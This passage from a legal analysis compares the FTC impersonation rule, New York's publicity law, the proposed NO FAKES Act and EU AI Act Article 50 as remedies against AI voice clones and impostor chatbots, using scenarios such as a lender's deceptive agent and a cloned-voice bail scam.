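Statutory damages help most when a defendant never appears in court. Brand owners regularly sue large groups of anonymous online sellers, have marketplaces freeze the sellers' accounts, and collect from the balances. This could work against an AI impostor that takes card payments, but it would work badly against the people behind Google Coin, whose customers paid in cryptocurrency.

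### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) impersonation rule, in effect since April 2024, does not require a trademark. It forbids anyone to pose as a business or government body, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one, in or affecting commerce. The falsehood must be material, meaning likely to affect a person's choice of goods or services or conduct regarding them. The rule also covers posing as a company's employee or executive.

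The rival's agent probably breaks this rule in its first message. The correction in the fifth message would be a weak excuse, because under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a seller may break the law by securing the first contact through deception, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The policy reaches much the same result as initial interest confusion without any argument about goodwill. The password thief who has no loans to sell is also easier to hold liable, since the FTC does not have to compare his services with Northgate's.

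Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so neither the bank nor a caller can sue under it. The FTC can ask a court for refunds to the people deceived, which the Lanham Act does not provide. It can also seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from those who knew, or should have known, that their conduct was unlawful. But it can't pursue every fraud, and it may never notice an agent that misleads a few hundred people.

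The rule does not cover impersonation of private individuals. In March 2024 the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed to add them. The FTC also asked whether to make firms such as AI platforms liable if they know, or have reason to know, that people are using their services to harm consumers through impersonation. This wording closely follows the *Inwood* test for suppliers in trademark law. The latest published step appears to be the FTC's December 2024 notice of an informal hearing, so the proposal has apparently not become law.

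Extending the rule to individuals would help the sister who receives a call in the retired teacher's cloned voice. But the definition of "material" might still exclude such a call, because it refers to choices and conduct about goods or services, and a plea for bail money involves neither in the usual sense. The FTC would do better to cover any false identity likely to make someone hand over money or information.

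### New York's law on names and voices

State publicity laws protect the person who is copied rather than the people who are deceived. Lehrman and Sage lost their trademark claims because their voices did not function as marks, but they could continue with claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Under those sections, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her name, picture or voice within New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She does not have to be famous or show that customers were confused.

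Lovo argued that by adding a section on digital replicas of the dead in 2021, New York had implied that the law did not cover AI clones of living people. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated figure could be a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention the living again. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also found that calling the clones Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman did not defeat the claim.

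Oetken also refused to dismiss the claims as too late. A plaintiff normally has one year to sue from the date of first publication, and Lovo had published some of its material much earlier. But a voice clone keeps producing new recordings, and Oetken thought each might count as a new publication.

This law would serve Northgate's spokeswoman well, because the rival uses her voice to attract borrowers. It is less certain to help the teacher, because New York courts define use in trade as use that draws business to a firm, and a scammer who asks the teacher's sister for bail money is not promoting a business.

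Other states have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers simulated voices and is not limited to advertising. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. Other state laws cover the impersonation of political candidates, and Wiley Rein distinguishes them from the commercial ones.

### The NO FAKES bill

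A proposal for a national version of these rights has appeared in Congress four times in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senators introduced the latest version on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported, citing Politico.

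The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a right to authorise digital replicas of his or her voice or appearance. A replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation readily identifiable as that individual. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it during their lives, which answers Oetken's worry that a company could buy a person's voice and use it against her. The right could last for up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept renewing it.

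The bill creates two kinds of liability:

- **Making a replica public.** A person or company would be liable for distributing or otherwise making available to the public a digital replica that the right holder had not authorised.
- **Supplying a tool for replicas.** A supplier would be liable if it primarily designed or marketed a product to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or if the product had little other commercial use.

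A general-purpose voice generator would fall outside the second category, and the bill expressly protects its supplier from liability for replicas that other people publish. The bill is more favorable to developers than the English ruling in the Getty case, but close to the American rule that general knowledge of misuse isn't enough to make a supplier liable.

Under the bill, most defendants would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised. Online services would normally become liable only after receiving a notice and failing to act on it. The knowledge requirement could matter in a case like that of Lovo, which told the actors that its use of their voices was "fully permissioned". A defendant who honestly misread a contract might escape liability under the bill, whereas in New York liability depends on whether the actors gave written consent.

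The newcomer who naturally sounds like Sage would be safe while she spoke for herself, because her own speech is not computer-generated. Her position would be less clear if she licensed a clone of her voice. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the other person lacks public recognition or her voice has no commercial value. Sage could argue that she is publicly recognized and that her voice has commercial value. Once Sage complained, the newcomer might no longer be able to claim she didn't know about the resemblance. Congress could fix this by stating that a clone of one consenting person is not a replica of another.

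Disclosing that a voice was artificial or that its owner had not authorised it would not be a defence. The exclusions cover news, commentary, satire, parody and some documentaries, among others, but most do not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill would also make anonymous publishers easier to find. After sending a proper notice to an online service, the right holder could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the service to identify the uploader, without first filing a lawsuit. The subpoena would not help if the service had only a false name, or if the impostor operated by telephone.

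The minimum award against a company that isn't an online service would be $25,000 for each "work" containing the replica. It is unclear what counts as a work when an AI agent talks to 50,000 people. If every call were a work, the total would be $1.25 billion. If the agent were a single work, the award would be $25,000 or the spokeswoman's losses plus the lender's profits from her voice, whichever was greater. The difference is large enough that a statute written for generative AI should specify how to count works.

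Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers a "free pass" to exploit people's voices, but the bill's main ban covers only replicas that somebody makes public. It would probably cover the rival lender's support line, which anyone can call, but probably not a single call to the teacher's sister. If so, the bill would miss one of the crimes its sponsors most want to prevent.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies support the bill. It would override some state claims about expressive works but preserve those that existed on 2 January 2025, so companies would have to comply with both the federal law and many older state laws.

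### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but it gives the person imitated no right to prevent the imitation.

A provider (usually the developer) must design a system that talks to people so that they learn it is AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". European judges describe trademark law's average consumer in almost the same words. A deepfake is an image, sound or video that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears authentic. A deployer that publishes one must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

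The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction or exposure, so the rival could not wait until its fifth message. But its agent could satisfy the chatbot duty by saying "I am Northgate's AI assistant." The lender would also have to disclose that the spokeswoman's voice was artificial, but callers could still think the bank had made the recording. The article leaves Northgate's main concern, the false affiliation, to other laws.

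National authorities enforce these duties and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. The proposal did not postpone the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes.

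### The rules side by side

| | Trademark confusion test | FTC rule | New York Civil Rights Law | NO FAKES bill (not law) | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers liability** | Use of a mark in commerce that makes confusion likely | Falsely posing as a business or government body, or claiming a link with one | Use of a name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent | Making an unauthorised replica public, or supplying a tool designed for one | Failing to disclose AI or a deepfake |
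| **Mark needed?** | Yes, though Rothman would exempt false endorsement | No | No | No | No |
| **Must anyone be deceived?** | Deception must be probable, not proved | The falsehood must be likely to influence people | No | No | No, but a deepfake must appear authentic |
| **State of mind** | None for direct liability; it affects remedies | None for a violation; knowledge, actual or implied, for penalties | None for ordinary damages; knowledge for punitive damages | Knowledge or wilful avoidance; for many online services, a notice | None for a breach; it can affect the fine |
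| **Who enforces** | The target | The FTC | The person imitated | The person, a licensee or heir, and some record companies | Public authorities |
| **Who is protected** | The target's commercial interests, and buyers indirectly | People who deal with the impostor | Living people | Individuals, living or dead | People who encounter AI systems or deepfakes |

### Confusion or copying

A rule based on confusion permits harmless imitation without listing every kind in advance. Suppose a chess club posts lessons in a famous player's cloned voice, and each lesson opens with a clear statement that he had no part in it. Nobody is misled, and he loses no work he would have accepted. Under the NO FAKES bill, the club would have to argue that the lessons were commentary or scholarship. If it failed, it could owe thousands of dollars per recording. A rule against copying makes every realistic imitation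 unlawful unless it fits an exception, so ordinary people depend on Congress having anticipated their case.

The bill itself uses deception as the test where copying would be too broad. Its exception for documentaries does not apply if a replica gives the false impression that the recording is authentic. The drafters evidently thought it more important to protect viewers of a historical film from a fake interview than to give the subject control over every reconstruction.

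The case for a copying rule is that it protects people like the teacher, whose voice is her own even though she has no customers and no mark. It also covers harm that occurs without deception, since a sexual deepfake can humiliate a person even when every viewer knows it is fake. Proof is simpler too, because the court can compare the recording with the person's real voice and check whether she consented, without needing a survey of how strangers understood a conversation.

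A copying rule doesn't protect a bank from an impostor who uses a stock voice, because saying "I'm calling from Northgate" copies no human being, and the bank has no voice or face to copy. The rule also gives the claim to the teacher, even though her sister lost the money. A rule against materially false identities, like the FTC's, fits both frauds better, provided that Congress lets the people who were deceived enforce it.
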